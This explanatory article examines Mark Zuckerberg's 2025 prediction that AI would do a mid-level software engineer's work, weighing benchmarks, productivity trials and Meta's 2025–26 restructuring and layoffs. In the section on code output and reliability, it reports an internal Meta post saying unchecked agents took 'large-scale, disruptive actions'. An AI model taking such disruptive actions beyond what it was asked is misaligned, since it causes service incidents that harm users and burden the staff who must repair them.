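# Zuckerberg's 2025 prediction that AI would do the work of a mid-level software engineer at Meta

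## What Zuckerberg said and how people took it

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, predicted that Meta and its competitors would probably have an AI that year that could act as a mid-level software engineer. Meta develops its own AI models and employs many such engineers. News outlets in several countries repeated the remark, often as an announcement that Meta would replace its programmers. Zuckerberg reworded the prediction twice in the following three weeks, and whether it came true depends a good deal on which version is used.

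### The podcast

Zuckerberg made the prediction in episode 2255 of the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience*, released on 10 January 2025. The episode lasted nearly three hours, according to Fortune (2025), and much of it was about content moderation and virtual reality. A little over two hours in, Rogan raised the fear that a superior machine intelligence would make people obsolete, and mentioned that AI had already learned to code.

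According to Speak's *#2255*, an automatic transcript of the episode, Zuckerberg answered that "probably in 2025" Meta and the other companies working on it would have "an AI that can effectively be a sort of mid level engineer", one "that you have at your company that can write code". The transcript has some errors ("Meta" appears as "Meh"), but Nolan (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is building an AI engineer to help with coding tasks*, quoted the same sentence.

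Zuckerberg said the AI would be very expensive to run at first and would then become more efficient. Over time, AI engineers would build much of the code in Meta's apps, and in the AI that Meta produces, "instead of people engineers". He didn't say when this would happen. He immediately added that he thought the technology would "augment the people working on it" and free them to be more creative. As an example, he said his daughter used to run out of Lego bricks but can now build whatever she wants in Minecraft.

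Rogan then said that people expect AI to eliminate a lot of jobs. Zuckerberg replied that it was too early to know. He began to guess that AI would lead to more creative jobs, but broke off to talk about the history of farming. He said that a century or more ago most people had to farm so that everyone could eat, whereas now about 2% do, and the rest have moved into other work or have more leisure. He expected working hours to keep shrinking. He acknowledged that this time might be different, but said people had feared becoming obsolete at every earlier step.

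None of this concerned staffing at Meta. The farming comparison is also less comforting for programmers than he seemed to intend. Society still has food but has lost nearly all its farmers, so a programmer could reasonably take the comparison as a prediction that programming jobs will disappear too.

### The job, and the kind of AI that might do it

Meta ranks its software engineers by numbered levels. New graduates usually join at E3, mid-level engineers are at E4 and senior engineers are at E5. A mid-level engineer completes ordinary projects with little supervision, while a new graduate needs more help and a senior engineer sets direction for others. Landymore, in *Zuckerberg Announces Plans to Automate Facebook Coding Jobs With AI*, cited Business Insider's figure for mid-level pay, somewhere in the mid-six figures a year.

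A software engineer spends only part of the working week writing code. To let users mute one kind of notification, for example, the engineer has to find out which systems send it, agree the change with the teams that own them, write the code and its tests, answer objections in review, release the change to a small share of users and fix whatever breaks. Much of this depends on knowing why earlier engineers built things as they did, and there may be no written record of their reasons.

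A coding agent is an AI system that takes a goal and works toward it over many steps, deciding for itself what to do next as it reads and edits code, runs tests and corrects its own errors. Autocomplete, the older kind of tool, suggests the next lines while an engineer types, and the engineer still has to choose what to do next and notice when the result is wrong. Because autocomplete needs somebody at the keyboard, only a coding agent could be a candidate for a mid-level engineer's job. Zuckerberg drew this distinction in April 2025, when he made a further forecast about AI and code. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* quotes him saying that he did not mean autocomplete and describing a system that takes a goal, runs tests and finds problems.

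### Two restatements in January

In a Facebook post on 24 January about Meta's plans for the year, quoted by TipRanks, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would build "an AI engineer that will start contributing increasing amounts of code" to its research and development. This wording is firmer than the podcast's in that Meta itself would build the AI and put it to work in 2025, but more modest in that the AI would only start to contribute.

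Zuckerberg gave the fullest version on 29 January, on Meta's quarterly earnings call with analysts. In his prepared remarks, he said he expected 2025 to be the year when it becomes "possible to build" an engineering agent with "coding and problem-solving abilities of around a good mid-level engineer" (*Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call*, 2025). He called this a profound milestone and thought that whichever company got there first would have an advantage in AI research. This was a weaker claim than the one he had made on the podcast, where he said that Meta and others would *have* such an AI, because an agent could become possible to build in 2025 without anyone finishing one that year. He also allowed that a company other than Meta might build it first.

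Zuckerberg went further in answer to the first question, when Brian Nowak, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked for examples of new uses for Meta's AI. At the end of his reply, he said he doubted that the AI engineer would be a product for outside customers any time soon, because the aim was to advance Meta's own research and development. He also did not expect an AI engineer to be "extremely widely deployed, changing all of development" that year. He said 2025 "lays the groundwork for a much more dramatic change in '26 and beyond". The transcript in Steiner's *Zuckerberg says he's focused on growing Facebook's 'cultural influence'* (2025) has the same answer. He kept to that timetable a year later, naming 2026 as the year AI would start to change work dramatically, according to Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026).

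Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said at the time that the company's coding assistant was helping engineers write code more quickly. She expected the assistant to begin generating its own code changes as Llama, Meta's family of AI models, improved. These changes would automate tool updates and improve the quality of existing code, which is maintenance work and much less demanding than the projects a mid-level engineer runs.

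Meta ended 2024 with over 74,000 employees, 10% more than a year earlier, and nearly 90% of the growth was in research and development. Li also expected headcount to keep growing in 2025, mostly in technical roles, and pay to be the second-largest cause of rising costs, after infrastructure. That Meta told investors to expect higher spending on technical staff strongly suggests it did not plan to need fewer engineers that year.

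Zuckerberg's remarks on the earnings call conflict less with what he told Rogan than the headlines suggested. He had already told Rogan that the AI would be expensive at first and that the larger change would come "over time". One could still object that the call was a retreat and that he should answer for what he said on the podcast, and this objection has some merit. Companies open earnings calls with a formal warning about forward-looking statements, as Meta did here, and executives choose their words more carefully there than on a podcast, where they improvise.

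### Three readings of the prediction

People who argued about the remark were often arguing about different claims:

- On the **capability reading**, an AI with a mid-level engineer's coding and problem-solving ability would exist in 2025.
- On the **deployment reading**, such an AI would be doing a mid-level engineer's work inside Meta in 2025.
- On the **replacement reading**, Meta would need fewer mid-level engineers in 2025 because AI did their work.

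Each claim is stronger than the one before it. AI might be able to do the work but go unused because it cost too much or Meta's internal systems were not ready for it. It might do much of the work while Meta kept hiring, if the company wanted more software than before. And a drop in the number of engineers would confirm that AI had replaced them only if AI caused the drop.

Zuckerberg's own words support the capability reading best. "Can effectively be," "possible to build" and the phrase about coding and problem-solving all describe an ability. But the podcast sentence is ambiguous. "That can write code" may mean that the AI need only match a mid-level engineer at producing code, or it may just describe what engineers do, in which case the AI would have to match the whole job. On the earnings call, Zuckerberg also mentioned problem-solving, which suggests something broader than producing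 code but still narrower than the whole job.

The phrase "that you have at your company" supports the deployment reading, as does the Facebook post, which mentions an AI engineer contributing code. Minutes before the prediction, Zuckerberg also told Rogan that people would one day have "AI coworkers" who might attend meetings as holograms, but he gave no date. His answer to Nowak rules out the strong form of this reading, in which AI engineers would be working all over Meta by December, but leaves open a narrow form in which a few teams would use such an AI for some of their code.

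The interpretation that Zuckerberg meant AI would replace engineers rests on his phrase "instead of people engineers". The phrase does describe substitution, but it refers to a later stage for which he gave no date, and to who writes the code rather than how many people Meta employs. His remark about augmenting people comes directly after it. Reading his answer as a plan to replace engineers in 2025 combines the year from the start of the answer with the substitution from the end.

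### Reactions in early 2025

Much of the press took the remark to mean that Meta might replace engineers with AI. On 11 January 2025, the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune ran the headline *Zuckerberg announces Meta plans to replace mid-Level engineers with AIs this year*, but the article itself got the plan backwards and said he would replace AI agents with mid-level engineers. Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Building AI That Can Write Code Like a Mid-Level Engineer* described an AI, likely to arrive that year, that could replace such engineers at the company. The trade press was a little more careful. ITPro's *A sign of things to come in software development?* presented the remark as a hint that Meta might begin replacing engineers as early as 2025, and also cited similar forecasts by the heads of Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business.

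Landymore, writing for the technology site Futurism, made the best case that Zuckerberg's prediction was a threat to jobs. Landymore conceded that Zuckerberg had not explicitly said he would replace staff, but thought he had clearly implied it. Other employers were already drawing the same conclusion. Salesforce's chief executive had said that the company would hire no software engineers in 2025, and Klarna's had boasted of shedding 22% of its workforce after adopting AI. The economic argument is that if a machine can do a mid-level engineer's work, and its price keeps falling, an employer has less and less reason to pay a mid-six-figure salary for that work, whatever the chief executive believes about creativity. This is a serious argument about the long run, but it is weaker for 2025, because Zuckerberg himself said the machine would be very expensive at first. It also assumes that Meta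 had a fixed amount of software to write.

Some people in the industry were calmer after watching the recording. Nick Cosentino, an engineering manager, admitted in Dev Leader Weekly's *AI Replacing Mid-Level Engineers* to forming opinions about the remark before watching the clip and to believing it was about the next five years. Cosentino complained that people online had turned a claim about an AI that can write code into an announcement that software engineers would cease to exist in 2025.

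On 14 January, four days after the podcast, Zuckerberg told staff that Meta would remove its lowest performers, about 5% of its workforce, faster than usual. Fortune's *Meta to cut roughly 5% of staff, targeting lowest performers* (2025) reported that this meant roughly 3,600 jobs and that Meta planned to hire new people to fill them. TechSpot mentioned the Rogan interview in its report on the cut, and R&D World discussed Zuckerberg's confidence in AI coding alongside the trouble software engineers were having finding work.

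Meta's 5% staff cut probably kept the idea that AI would replace engineers in circulation, but it cannot have started it, because The Express Tribune's headline appeared three days earlier. The cut is evidence against that idea. Futurism noted at the time that Zuckerberg had written of wanting to "bring new people in", which was hard to reconcile with AI being about to take over the work, and guessed that the technology was not yet good enough. When the cut took effect in February, some of those who lost their jobs disputed that they were low performers, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Meta's 'low performer' layoffs disputed by fired staffers and criticized by experts*. People Matters' *Meta begins laying off 5% of its global workforce* added that Meta was speeding up its hiring of machine learning engineers in the same period. If Meta was using the cut to change its mix of staff, it was making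 room for people who build AI rather than having AI do the departed employees' jobs.

The most common objection among developers was that coding is only part of the job. An AI tool might write a correct function on request yet be unable to track how a very large codebase fits together, recall which designs had already failed, or predict what a change in one service would break in another. On this view, AI could match a mid-level engineer at coding and still be far from able to do the whole job. This is a strong objection to the reading that AI would replace engineers, and to any deployment that leaves AI unsupervised. It is weaker against the reading that AI would match their capabilities, particularly if the phrase "that can write code" limits the claim to coding. The objection also depended on the faults of early 2025 tools, and some who raised it thought those faults might be fixed within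 the year.

Others found the prediction believable because developers had already adopted AI so quickly. Nolan noted in the January article that AI was producing more than a quarter of new code at Google, with human engineers overseeing it. ITPro cited a 2024 Stack Overflow survey in which 76% of developers used AI coding tools or planned to. These figures show rapid adoption, mostly of assistants, but are weak evidence of whether an AI could complete a project on its own. The arrival of agents was a better reason to take Zuckerberg seriously. On the earnings call, an analyst mentioned Operator, an agent that OpenAI had demonstrated the week before, and Zuckerberg said that people would soon give an AI a whole task, such as writing an app, and let it use as much computing power as they were willing to pay for. He expected this to become increasingly common "over the next year or two", a looser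 schedule than the one he had given Rogan.

The last group of sceptics doubted the prediction because of who made it. Nolan reported that Meta planned to invest between $60 billion and $65 billion in 2025, up from $38 billion to $40 billion the year before, and Zuckerberg had announced the AI engineer and the spending in the same post. An impressive forecast helps an executive in that position with investors and with the researchers he hopes to recruit. That is a good reason to want evidence from outside Meta, though it does not make the forecast false. The suspicion fits the podcast better than the earnings call, where Zuckerberg told investors that most of the business opportunity in Meta's AI assistant and agents would come after 2025.

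## Whether AI could do a mid-level engineer's work by the end of 2025

Zuckerberg made his prediction about Meta "as well as the other companies" working on AI. The capability reading requires only that a capable enough AI existed, so any company's AI could make the prediction true. By December 2025, the leading coding agents could write correct code for many clearly described tasks that take a skilled person several hours. But nobody had shown that an agent could take an ordinary project from a vague request to a working release with little supervision, as a mid-level engineer does.

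### The case that it could

In December 2025, developers could choose among several coding agents, including Claude Code from the AI company Anthropic, OpenAI's Codex and the agent in the code editor Cursor. The models behind them had improved quickly that autumn. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September and Claude Opus 4.5 in November. OpenAI, which had released GPT-5 in August, released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November and GPT-5.2 in December.

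AI companies usually reported how such models did on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. The agent receives a bug report or feature request, along with the project's code from before the fix. It edits the code, and a program then runs the project's tests, including those that came with the human fix. The agent passes if the problem is gone and nothing else has broken.

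In early 2025 the best models solved 40% to 52% of these problems, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. GPT-5 scored 74.9% in August, and the top scores were close to 80% by the end of November, according to Zero Shot Press' *The November Revolution*.

METR's own main measure is the time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it and found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success, which in simplified form is

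p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released six weeks after the podcast, had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, so the best models of January 2025 were probably at or somewhat below an hour. Claude Opus 4.5, the highest scorer METR had measured by the end of December, had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. Both estimates come from the enlarged set of 228 tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January 2026, and they are approximate because METR corrected an error in its calculations that March. Even so, the horizon grew faster than before. At the old rate of doubling, one hour in February would have become about two and a half hours by November, but the estimate for Opus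 4.5 was more than five.

METR's task times come from people with about five years of relevant experience on average, which is a fair match for a mid-level engineer. Statistical work on the measure also suggests that the 2025 gain was real. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI, so a model's time horizon can rise from 3 minutes to 30 without the model improving much. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder, and most of the progress in 2025 fell in that range.

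Some experienced programmers noticed the change in their own work. Simon Willison, a software developer with a widely read blog about AI tools, wrote on 4 January 2026 that he thought GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 had crossed "an invisible capability line", after which many much harder coding problems became solvable (Willison, 2026). This is one user's impression, but it fits the measurements.

An agent that succeeds on half its tasks saves less than half of an engineer's time, because the engineer doesn't know in advance which tasks will fail and has to check them all. Suppose a task would take an engineer four hours, and that describing it to an agent and checking the result takes one. The engineer then spends one hour when the agent succeeds and five when it fails. The average is three hours, a saving of a quarter, provided the check catches every failure. Trying again helps only on some tasks.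 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Opus 4.5 could handle only much shorter tasks at a higher success rate. On METR's earlier task set, its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A curve through those two points gives a success rate of about 71% on one-hour tasks and 43% on eight-hour tasks. The 27-minute figure is uncertain because it falls in the range where task length has little effect on success. METR (2026) found in March that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve often raise the 80% horizon and mostly lower the 50% one. An employer would still want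 an engineer to succeed on well over 71% of one-hour tasks, although people fail some tasks too, and METR's human times leave out those who failed.

### The case that it could not

Passing a project's tests is a lower standard than satisfying its maintainers, who decide which changes enter its code. METR asked four maintainers to review 296 changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified problems and that had all passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted, without knowing which changes AI had written.

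The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human changes, so some of their rejections were a matter of taste or chance. After adjusting for this, METR found that they would have rejected roughly half of the agents' test-passing changes. Across all the problems, including those where the agents failed the tests, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke something else or did not really fix the problem.

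This greatly weakens the argument from benchmark scores, though it doesn't show that agents were incapable of acceptable work. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human engineer usually gets comments and revises. METR thought better instructions would fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5 might have done better, since the newer Anthropic models had already improved mainly in code quality. SWE-bench Verified can also reject valid fixes. OpenAI has pointed out that a project's tests can be too strict because their writers had one particular fix in mind. This happened rarely in METR's sample. Maintainers looked at failed attempts on 27 problems and found one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

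The problems are also small. In METR's sample, the human fix changed about 17 lines of code on average. A mid-level engineer makes many changes of that size, but an ordinary project is much bigger.

METR's longer tasks address the problem of size, but they are self-contained and come with clear instructions and a score that a computer can work out. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the codebase, and warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result. The data are also thinnest for the long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and used estimates for the rest.

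METR's randomised trial used tasks closer to ordinary work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects had about 1.1 million lines of code each. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours, and the researchers randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

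The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Specialists in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and specialists in machine learning 38%.

Sceptics of Zuckerberg's prediction have good reason to cite this trial, but it is weaker evidence of what AI could do by December than they might suppose. METR collected the data between February and June, before the autumn models were released. It measured how fast people work with AI, not what an agent can do alone, and the developers had an unusual advantage because they knew the code intimately. The trial's more lasting lesson is that impressions like Willison's need support from measurement, since the developers believed they were 20% faster when they were 19% slower.

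Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but had trouble because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. The new trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first one, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include no effect, ranging from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning developers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new ones.

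METR called these results unreliable and thought they probably understated the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusal easier, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long anything had taken. The follow-up makes it likely that AI was speeding developers up by the end of 2025, but the size of the effect is unknown. In a later survey, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR (2026) doubted that the gains were that large, and its own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates.

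The most discouraging results for AI in 2025 came from tests on whole paid projects. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave agents real freelance jobs, with the client's brief and files, and had people judge whether a client would accept the work. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them. Completing a commission without help is closer to a job than fixing a bug is, but the result is a poor measure of software engineering. The projects came from many kinds of remote work, including design, animation and architecture, where the agents had trouble with visual files, so an AI could fail nearly all of them and still be an excellent programmer.

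### One engineer's week

The two cases partly concern different work. The earlier example of letting users mute one kind of notification makes this easier to see. Suppose that job fills a mid-level engineer's 40-hour week. The hours below are invented, and real weeks vary widely.

| Part of the week | Hours | Did the 2025 software tests cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying the request and agreeing it with other teams | 6 | No. The agents began with a written description |
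| Changing the code | 14 | Yes. SWE-bench Verified, METR's time horizons and its developer trial all covered this |
| Review: answering objections and checking a colleague's code | 8 | In part. METR's maintainers judged agents' first attempts, with no chance to reply |
| Rollout, and watching for trouble | 5 | No |
| An incident: finding out why notifications have stopped arriving, and repairing the service | 7 | In part. METR's tasks included hard debugging, but on no live service with users waiting |

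The tests covered 14 of the 40 hours well and another 15 in part. There is almost no evidence either way for the remaining 11. Agents may have been quite good at reading the error logs after a release, for example. Sceptics can't count these hours as failures, but anyone who says that an AI "can effectively be" an engineer needs some evidence about them.

The parts also depend on one another. If the engineer misunderstands the request on Monday, the code written on Wednesday will be useless even if it has no bugs. An agent that got each of the five parts right 80% of the time, independently, would get the whole week right only about a third of the time. In practice colleagues catch many of the mistakes, but a mid-level engineer mostly works without that kind of supervision.

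If Zuckerberg meant an AI that could match a mid-level engineer at writing code for a well-described task, he was about right, though only because of models that arrived in the last weeks of the year. On the earnings call he also included problem-solving, which is a harder standard to meet. The maintainers' verdicts count against that claim on real problems, although the time horizons support it on tidy ones. The most important evidence about the whole job is missing, and the available evidence suggests that agents still needed an engineer to set up their work and check it.

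### The position in late 2026

By November 2026 there was much better evidence about agents doing real work inside a company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to coding agents. In October the agents finished, without human help, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that the rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegated, so better agents may not explain the whole rise.

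Success varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. The second task is much closer to what a mid-level engineer at Meta does. Researchers OpenAI interviewed also complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

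METR found a similar weakness when it extended its tests that month to longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models kept improving fast at coding, where a computer can check the answer.

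Neither the progress agents had made by October 2026 nor their remaining failures can settle whether Zuckerberg was right about 2025. The March figure is more relevant because it dates from only three months after his deadline. That month, OpenAI's agents were finishing fewer than a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers gave them, although METR's curve for Opus 4.5 in December put success on tidy tasks of that length at better than half. The two figures come from different models and different work, and researchers may give agents their hardest problems. But the difference is in the direction one would expect if clean tests had made the agents of late 2025 look more capable of an engineer's work than they were.

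## What happened to engineering at Meta in 2025 and 2026

Meta's engineers began using coding agents during 2025, and by the company's own measure, output per engineer rose about 30%. Meta kept hiring that year. In January 2026, its leaders began planning to hand much of the staff's daily work to agents. Meta laid off about 10% of its employees in May but canceled a further round of cuts, and in July Zuckerberg admitted that agents had not improved as quickly as he had expected.

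### Coding agents at Meta in 2025

In his January 2025 Facebook post, Zuckerberg promised that Meta would build its own AI engineer, but the company's models were not ready for that. In mid-2025, Meta (2025) told investors it was still working on two updates to Llama 4, and that a new team was developing models to push the frontier "in the next year or so". Zuckerberg later said the company had spent 2025 rebuilding the foundations of its AI programme.

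At least some of the agents that impressed Meta's leaders came from a competitor. Zuckerberg told staff that when the leaders planned the company's restructuring in January and February 2026, they were "super optimistic" about tools like Anthropic's Claude Code, according to Aaj News' *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. This counts against the promise in the Facebook post but not against the deployment reading, which only requires an AI to do the work, regardless of who made it.

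WhatsCode, an internal AI system for engineers at Meta's messaging service WhatsApp, produced more than 3,000 code changes that engineers accepted over 25 months, or about 120 a month. An accepted change may be a one-line repair or a large part of a new feature, so it is impossible to tell from the count alone how many engineers' work the system did.

The share of Meta's code that AI writes is another possible test of the prediction. Zuckerberg forecast that share in April 2025, but neither he nor Susan Li, the chief financial officer, gave a measured figure in their prepared remarks to investors in January or July 2026. Even a reliable figure would not settle whether AI did the work of a mid-level engineer, because AI could write most of a company's code while engineers still decided what to build, checked the code and repaired it.

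### The results Meta reported in January 2026

On 28 January 2026, Li gave investors the first figures directly relevant to the deployment reading. Li said output per engineer had risen 30% since the beginning of 2025, mostly because of coding agents, whose adoption jumped in the fourth quarter (Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2026). Output among "power users" of AI coding tools had risen 80% in a year. Li expected growth to speed up over the following half-year.

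If output means finished work of the same quality, ten engineers were doing what thirteen had done a year earlier, and agents accounted for more than half of the gain. That would be a large effect for one year. It fits the narrow form of the deployment reading, in which some teams would use agents for part of their code. It does not show that any agent worked as a mid-level engineer, because thousands of people each saving an hour or two a day could produce the same 30% gain.

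Li did not say how "output" was measured. It might be a count of code changes, completed projects or some weighted score. Suppose an engineer adds the option to mute one kind of notification and submits the work as four small changes instead of one. A count of changes would quadruple even though users get the same feature. Agents can produce small changes quickly, so this count could rise fast without much benefit. Li also didn't say whether the figure allows for time spent reviewing the extra code or for what the agents cost to run.

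The 80% figure is even harder to interpret, because heavy users of a tool are often people whose work suits it or who were getting faster anyway. Other engineers would not necessarily gain as much by copying them. Zuckerberg said on the same call that there was a "big delta" between people who use agents well and people who don't. That gap may come partly from skill with the tools and partly from differences between the people and their jobs.

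Meta ended 2025 with over 78,800 employees, 6% more than a year earlier. Li attributed the rise to hiring in areas such as advertising, infrastructure, AI research and compliance, and said technical hires had increased spending on pay. The total covers all staff, so the number of mid-level engineers could have fallen, but Meta's results contain no evidence that it did. If the prediction meant that AI would replace these engineers, it failed for 2025.

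Zuckerberg still expected AI to start changing work dramatically in 2026, and said "a single very talented person" was starting to be able to do projects that once needed big teams. He declined to say in which quarter the gains would arrive, but said he hoped to use them to get more done. Li expected pay to be the second-largest cause of rising costs in 2026, again because of technical hiring. Investors on the call would have had little reason to expect large layoffs.

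### Project OT

That same month, Zuckerberg and his senior executives had met at his compound in Hawaii and drawn up a plan, code-named Project OT (short for Organisation Transformation), for much smaller teams. AI agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of staff would supervise the agents. Katie Paul of Reuters described the plan in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, an investigation published on 26 August 2026 that drew on internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people.

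Meta executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%. An internal document called the AI-Native Playbook set out a plan to replace product teams of 10 to 20 specialists with pods of three to five people, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. Engineers, designers and product managers would all have the title "builder", and each unit head would oversee 30 to 50 people. At least 11 units had adopted pods by June.

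Meta planned to restructure in two waves, in May and November, moving some employees to new units and laying off others. One human-resources executive projected job cuts at least as large as those of three years earlier, which had removed about 25% of staff. On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November wave. The next day Meta laid off about 8,000 people, roughly 10% of its workforce, and that week it moved 7,000 others into AI work.

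Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed course. By May many employees were in open revolt, internal data suggested that agents were bringing smaller gains than hoped, and some investors were questioning what Meta had gained from its spending on AI. Any of these might have influenced him, but the timing alone is not enough to tell which did.

Meta confirmed that Project OT existed and described it as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move people into priority areas such as producing training data for AI. It said the 60% figure came from scenarios for certain teams, that the exercise excluded several major units and that it never intended to cut 60% of the whole company. According to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, Meta also said the scenarios always allowed for moving people to other work instead of laying them off. Leaders dropped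 the November layoffs before deciding how many people to cut.

Meta's objection to the 60% figure is fair, since companies explore many scenarios that they never adopt. Still, in early 2026 Meta's leaders took seriously the idea that agents could do enough of the work for Meta to need far smaller teams. The press had attributed roughly this plan to Zuckerberg a year earlier, when Meta was still expanding its technical staff.

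The May layoffs are weaker evidence that AI had replaced anyone. The restructuring was partly meant to pay for AI infrastructure, on which Meta expected to spend at least $130 billion in 2026, and a company can cut jobs to afford AI before AI is able to do those jobs. Engineers also do not seem to have been laid off at a higher rate than other staff. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, put their rate at also about 10% (Orosz, in *The Pulse*). If agents had been replacing staff in the jobs agents did best, one would expect the rate for engineers to have been higher.

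### Far more code, somewhat more for users

In a June 2026 post, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, who was overseeing the AI transformation, reported that code changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220% in a year, while changes that reached users as new or upgraded features had risen 36%. Meta declined to comment on its internal data.

For every 100 code changes a year earlier there were now 320, and for every 100 changes that reached users there were 136. Dividing one growth factor by the other gives

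1.36 / 3.20 ≈ 0.43

so the number of user-facing changes per code change fell by more than half. A simple explanation is that agents wrote a great deal of code that did little for users.

The two counts may cover different work, however. The 220% refers to internal platforms and infrastructure, which users never see directly. If feature teams wrote 36% more code, all as useful as before, and infrastructure teams used agents to clean up old systems and made 220% more changes, the ratio would still be 0.43, even though no team had become less effective. Infrastructure work may also take months to help anyone build a feature, and neither count measures how large or valuable a change is.

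A 36% rise in user-facing changes is substantial, but it falls far short of what the plan required. A team that loses 60% of its members has to produce two and a half times as much per person to maintain its output.

Reliability got worse over the same period. Major technical and security incidents, including service disruptions and possible data leaks, rose 40%, and the time staff spent on them rose 70%. The average incident therefore took about 21% more staff time (1.70 / 1.40). According to an internal post in April, unchecked agents were responsible for "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute".

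It is less clear whether agents made each change riskier. Incidents rose much less than code changes did, so there were fewer incidents per change. Incidents per feature reaching users rose only about 3% (1.40 / 1.36 ≈ 1.03). Users and engineers still faced more incidents in total. The 2025 tests of agents had also barely covered finding and repairing faults in a live service, which is part of an engineer's job.

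### Other explanations

Meta made many other changes in the spring of 2026, so the internal figures don't isolate the effect of its agents. According to Orosz, infrastructure and product teams lost 20% to 30% of their engineers to AI training work, such as labelling data, around the time of the layoffs. Some teams shrank by 30% to 40% in total and struggled to keep up. Some of the engineers who left took their knowledge of particular systems with them.

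Losing such people could easily cause more incidents and slower repairs, even if the agents were excellent. Small teams are also fragile. Orosz thinks a healthy on-call rota, in which engineers take turns responding to alerts, needs at least six people, which is more than a pod has.

These losses cannot explain all of the trouble, because some of it came earlier. Infrastructure teams were reporting signs of declining reliability in March, and the post about disruptive agents dates from April, while the layoffs and most of the transfers came in May. Agents probably contributed to the incidents, and the departures then made them harder to deal with. The published figures don't show how much each contributed.

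Morale was also falling. Reuters had reported in March that Meta was planning layoffs that might affect 20% or more of its staff, a report the company called speculative. Meta then installed software on its US employees' computers that recorded keystrokes and mouse movements so that agents could learn from them, and many employees concluded that they were training their replacements. The share of favourable answers in Meta's internal survey fell from 74% to 55%. Frightened or resentful engineers may well work less carefully. They may also have a reason to describe the agents as a failure, although that could hardly affect a count of code changes.

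Of the possible explanations, pressure to use AI bears most directly on the 220% figure. In June 2026 Meta told staff that it would limit their use of AI tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, weeks after pushing them to adopt the tools. Costs had reached billions of dollars, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Mann, 2026). If employees believe that managers want to see heavy use of AI, some will have agents write code that nobody needs. Part of the increase in code changes could therefore come from this pressure, and better management might remove that part.

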